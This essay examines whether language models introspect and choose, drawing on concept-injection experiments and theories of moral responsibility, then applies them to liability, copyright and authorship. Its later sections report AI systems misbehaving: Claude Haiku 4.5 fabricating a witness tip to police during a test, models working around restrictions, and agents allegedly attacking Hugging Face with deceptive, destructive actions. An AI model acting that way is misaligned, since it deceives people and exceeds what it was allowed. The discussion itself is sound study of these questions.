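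The insertion might have made the model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey tested this by inserting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the models did not say yes more often. The vector might also have pushed the model to mention bread, which it could do most easily by claiming to detect a thought. When Lindsey gave it another way to mention bread, by telling it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

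The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injected thoughts, the model appeared to notice the concept in just 2 of 50 trials. Even in successful trials, the model may have invented the details. It sometimes described the thought as overly intense or claimed to have an emotional reaction to it, but neither claim was verified in the experiment.

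### Asking whether a word was intended

A related experiment by Lindsey comes closer to choice. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model normally replied that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but inserted the vector for bread into the model's activations before the word appeared. The model now often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Inserting the same vector after the word did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to have checked the word at least partly against its earlier activations, not just against the text of the conversation.

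Unlike the models in Wu's experiment, this model based its report on something that wasn't in the transcript. The report was still wrong, because the model had not intended to say "bread". It had only been made to represent the concept beforehand, and it couldn't tell the difference. Lindsey suggests that the result could come from a fairly simple mechanism that compares each word with what the model had previously predicted. Such a mechanism would help identify words that someone else had put into the model's answer, but it wouldn't help determine whether the model had compared alternatives before settling on a word, because a stored phrase would match its predictions as well as a considered one.

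### Objections to calling this introspection

Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through an internal route, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in that state. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is about to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that word has become the most probable. To rule this out, researchers need evidence that the model represents being in the state, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of this.

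In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that introspection needs a subject who persists over time, and that language models have none. Different computers may process successive messages in a conversation, and nothing connects them the way memories and intentions connect the stages of a person's life. On this view, a model's description of its thoughts is like a fictional character's diary, which can be full of self-examination although the character never existed.

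Zakharova also argues that people can't be mistaken about whose thoughts they are introspecting. You may be wrong about why you feel uncertain, but you can't discover that the uncertainty was your neighbour's. But models often judge their own states from text that would support the same conclusion about another system. Zakharova's example is a test in which a model estimates its own temperature setting. The model could do this by looking at how varied its writing is, and someone else could make the same estimate from the same text.

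This objection has less force against Lindsey's experiments, because the inserted concept wasn't in any text that another reader could see. Zakharova makes another objection in the same paper that applies more directly, which is that far too many systems would count as introspective if introspection required only monitoring one's own states and using the results to guide behaviour. A laptop does both when it measures its processor's temperature and turns on a fan, but nobody thinks it introspects.

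That seems a good reason to be careful with the word "introspection", but it doesn't make the reports worthless. The laptop's temperature reading is excellent evidence about its processor. A model's report could likewise be good evidence about how it reached a decision, even if the model has no lasting self and no experience of deciding.

### When a report is evidence

A report is evidence of a state if the model is more likely to make it when the state is present than when it is absent:

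strength of the evidence = P(report, if the state is present) / P(report, if the state is absent)

Suppose a travel model writes "I compared the train and the plane" 95% of the time, whether or not anything like a comparison took place. The ratio is 1, so the report is no evidence of a comparison. When a concept was inserted, the model correctly reported it about 20% of the time. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the ratio is at least 0.20 / 0.03, or about 7. A correct report is therefore fairly strong evidence that the concept was there. If the model reports nothing, the ratio is about 0.8, which is hardly any evidence that the concept was absent.

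These figures apply to single concepts that researchers inserted, and a reason for a decision is more complicated. Lindsey reviews some experiments that come closer to testing reports of such reasons. In one, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The model could then state those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of its own decisions. Because the weights were random, it could not have learned them from ordinary training text. In an earlier test by other researchers, models predicted which of two equally suitable rules they would follow in a given situation only slightly better than chance.

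Both features of the GPT-4o experiment matter. A report has to depend on the state it describes; otherwise the model would give the same report without that state. The report also has to be hard to produce from training text alone. "I took the cheapest option" fails this second condition, because most travellers would say it and a model could guess it without any access to its own processing.

For the travel agent, researchers could train one copy of a model to give price three times as much weight as speed, and another to do the reverse, without ever stating these preferences in words. They could ask each copy what matters most to it before it has recommended anything. If each copy named the attribute it was trained to favor, and its answer changed when the researchers altered the activations that encode that preference, its explanation of why it recommended the train would deserve some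 trust.

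## Does responsibility depend on whether the model chose?

Suppose an AI travel agent books a train that no longer runs, and the traveller misses a job interview. Someone who calls the agent responsible could mean that it caused the harm, that it should answer for the harm, or that it deserves blame.

Something can cause a harm without choosing to, as when a falling branch kills someone. People also often have to explain, put right or pay for harms they didn't choose. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, and an employer for a driver's crash. Evidence of choice matters most for blame, though choice is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. A dog that chooses to bite doesn't deserve blame, and a driver may deserve blame for forgetting to check the mirror, even though forgetting wasn't a choice.

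### Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions

In an influential account, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that moral responsibility requires what they call guidance control. An agent has guidance control over an action if the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is the process that produced the action, such as deliberation, habit or a seizure.

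Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter first published in 1998, start from a weaker condition. A mechanism is weakly responsive if, in at least one possible situation, it would lead the agent to act differently for a good reason. This condition is too broad, because a man who attacks strangers and would refrain only if one of them wore a green hat might meet it, provided he regarded the hat as a reason.

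Fischer and Ravizza separate recognising reasons from acting on them. To be responsible, an agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. The agent can act on them much less regularly, because people who know they should stop gambling but rarely manage to are still responsible for gambling.

The first half of this condition suggests a test for the travel agent. Researchers could raise the train fare in steps and see when the agent stops recommending the train. An agent that rejected a fare of £200 but accepted £400 for the same journey would not be recognising cost in an understandable pattern. They could also tell the agent that somebody had stolen the cheapest ticket, to see whether a moral reason changes its recommendation. They would have to keep the rest of the set-up the same, since a model may use a different mechanism when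 it reasons in writing than when it answers at once.

Current models would probably get mixed results. Gemma 3 12B took an adviser's accuracy into account but gave disagreement too much weight, and most of the models asked about the car wash overlooked the purpose of the trip.

The second half of Fischer and Ravizza's condition is harder to apply to a model. They require a mechanism to react to only one good reason because they think a mechanism that can do so can react to any. That is debatable even for people, and it seems a poor assumption about a model, which may have learned to react to prices but not to stolen tickets. Critics also point out that someone could meet the whole condition and still be unable to recognise the one reason that should have stopped them, and blaming that person seems unfair. Testing whether a model can respond to the particular reason at issue would be safer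 than inferring this from its general record.

### Whether the mechanism is the model's own

Fischer and Ravizza think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. People do this by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do, accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for it, and basing both attitudes on evidence. Children learn this as their parents and teachers hold them to account. Someone who acts because of a secretly implanted device has not taken responsibility for the device.

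A model's written "I take full responsibility" is very little evidence that it regards the process behind its output as its own, or that it has good evidence for this, because the training text contains so many apologies. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" is more informative. A model that accepts a planted word as its own has failed to notice roughly the kind of interference that the ownership condition is supposed to exclude.

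It is unclear whether training is more like an upbringing or an implant. Children don't choose their upbringing either, so the developers' choice of training doesn't by itself rule out ownership. But a child keeps learning from other people's complaints, whereas a model's weights stay the same until its developers train it again. Keshet requires commitments that an agent can answer for, and would expect models to fail here even if they responded well to reasons.

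### Frankfurt's hidden controller

The tests for choice check whether the model would have acted differently if its reasons had been different. Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1969 paper, *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, that an agent can be responsible for an action even if it could not have done anything else, although the tests may seem to imply the opposite.

In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can control what Jones decides but would rather not reveal his intentions, so he waits until Jones is about to decide and will step in only if Jones is going to choose something else. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

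One reply is that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have begun to decide differently, which would have prompted Black to step in. Fischer thinks this flicker of freedom is too slight to be what makes Jones responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* summarises his and Ravizza's conclusion that guidance control doesn't require the ability to do otherwise, only that the process that actually led to the action responds suitably to reasons. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, a reply to critics, Fischer calls his overall position semicompatibilism, the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism even if the freedom to do otherwise isn't.

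Suppose a travel company adds a filter that replaces any other recommendation with the train. The model compares the options and recommends the train because it is cheaper, so the filter does nothing. Researchers who tested the whole product would find that it still recommended the train after they tripled the fare, and might wrongly conclude that cost played no part in the original recommendation. To find out what produced that recommendation, they would have to test the model without the filter.

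Frankfurt's case therefore makes the fixed random seed less important for responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza don't need List's argument that a deterministic system has alternatives, but they still need evidence that the process responded to reasons, so the experiments matter as much to them as to List.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Somebody usually has to answer for an AI system's actions long before anyone has established whether it chose them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, though it had seen nobody. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip went to spam and never reached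 the homicide investigators.

Anthropic had the model invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October.

The police directed their complaints at Anthropic, calling the delay unacceptable and demanding stronger safeguards. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved in this and similar cases, and said it was changing its training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in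 our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a category of incident in which Claude submitted a sensitive form "when it should not have". That wording applies a standard to Claude's conduct, but Anthropic was the one that answered for it.

The published facts don't show whether Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to send the tip. The message reads like a stock witness statement with a street name added, so the model may have filled in the form with whatever people typically write there. It may also have treated a completed form as the goal of its task. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence explains the tip poorly, because the instructions didn't forbid using forms.

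Researchers could test this by giving the model copies of the page on a closed test site. One copy might say that detectives read every tip and that false tips take time from real cases. If the model kept submitting tips at the same rate, harm to an investigation was probably not a reason it could act on. That result would count against blaming the model and would help Anthropic decide what to fix. Anthropic would still have to answer for what the model did.

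### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*).

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, but it describes a similar attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees, and said it made no difference whether the information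 came from a chatbot or a static page. A later analysis by the California Legislature says that the autonomy defence "has not been legally tested", so AB 316 bars the defence before any court has ruled on its merits.

Under the law, a plaintiff still has to prove the usual elements of a claim, such as a lack of reasonable care, so companies aren't liable for everything their systems do. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would keep out relevant evidence about an AI system. The final text expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. The travel company could argue that the railway had cancelled the train a minute before the booking, but not that its agent acted on its own.

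Evidence about how a model works can still affect a case by showing whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warns that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers don't foresee, which makes it harder for courts to apply the usual tests of fault. But good evidence that a model pursues goals could hurt its developer, because a company that knows its agents will do almost anything to finish a task can hardly claim it didn't foresee the result.

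California makes a similar argument in its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. That July, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face over about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take deceptive and destructive actions to complete their tasks. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but they show how a plaintiff can describe agents as pursuing goals and still place all the fault with the company.

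### Copyright and memorised works

Whether a model retrieved something can matter a great deal in copyright law. A songwriter who independently arrives at an existing melody hasn't infringed copyright, but one who copies it may have, even without realising it. In 1976 a US court ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the song "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". The judge didn't think Harrison had chosen to copy the song, but ruled that retrieving it from memory was enough for infringement.

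In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) apply US copyright law to language models. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They argue that such a model is itself a "copy" in the legal sense, whether or not anyone ever prompts it to produce the text. They take no position on whether such copies are lawful.

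OpenAI took a different position after *The New York Times* showed that GPT-4 could reproduce long passages of its articles. It said the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, which implies that the user was responsible for any copying. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains the newspaper's lead article, if you measure exactly the right part of it and convert the length into text. The comparison fails because the measuring instructions would have to contain about as much information as the article, whereas the snippet that led Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce *Harry Potter* contained almost none of the book.

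Two European courts reached opposite results within a week in November 2025. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights had never stored or reproduced them. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that their presence in the weights was itself a reproduction. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the output, because simple prompts had been enough to produce them. The courts applied different laws, but they also had different evidence, as the Munich court could compare the songs with nearly identical output.

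Even a copy in the weights may be lawful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), US judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the authors' books and still ruled that training on the books was fair use. The authors had not alleged that infringing copies reached users.

None of these rulings depended on whether a model chose its words. Suppose a model compared several songs and quoted one in full because it judged that song the most comforting for a grieving user. The model would still have copied the lyrics, even though it chose the song for a reason.

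### Credit for pictures and proofs

Credit raises the same problem as blame, since praising someone for a result usually assumes that they did more than cause it. But formal authorship, like legal liability, can depend on other criteria.

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. The court noted that copyright normally lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, can pass to the author's heirs, and needs a signature to be transferred. These rules make sense only if authors are human. The court didn't ask how the machine had produced the picture, so proof that the machine had considered ten compositions and rejected nine would not have helped Thaler. People can still claim copyright in works they make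 with AI's help.

Mathematicians have no such statute to apply, and they disagree about authorship. Quanta Magazine described three practices in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

Readers traditionally learn from the author's name on a proof who had the ideas, who will answer for mistakes and whom to admire. When OpenAI signs a paper, readers know who can correct or withdraw it, but not which people or system produced the argument. Claude's name shows where the argument came from, although Claude can't correct anything unless somebody runs it. Crediting only humans keeps a person answerable, but is awkward if no person had the central idea.

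Evidence of choice mainly affects how much there is to admire. If a model picked an unlikely technique because it saw why the technique would suit the problem, that resembles what people admire in a mathematician. A proof found by trying every known technique would be equally valid, but there would be less insight to praise. Earlier researchers whose work contributed to a proof deserve proper credit however its techniques were selected, as they did for the Yang–Mills proof.

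Anthropic thus names Claude as the author of proofs but itself took responsibility for the Philadelphia tip. This is consistent if authorship only records where an argument came from. But if it also means that Claude deserves praise, Anthropic needs to explain why Claude would not deserve blame for the tip. Claude Haiku 4.5 is smaller than the models that write proofs and may respond to fewer reasons. This might explain it, but the difference in ability would need testing.
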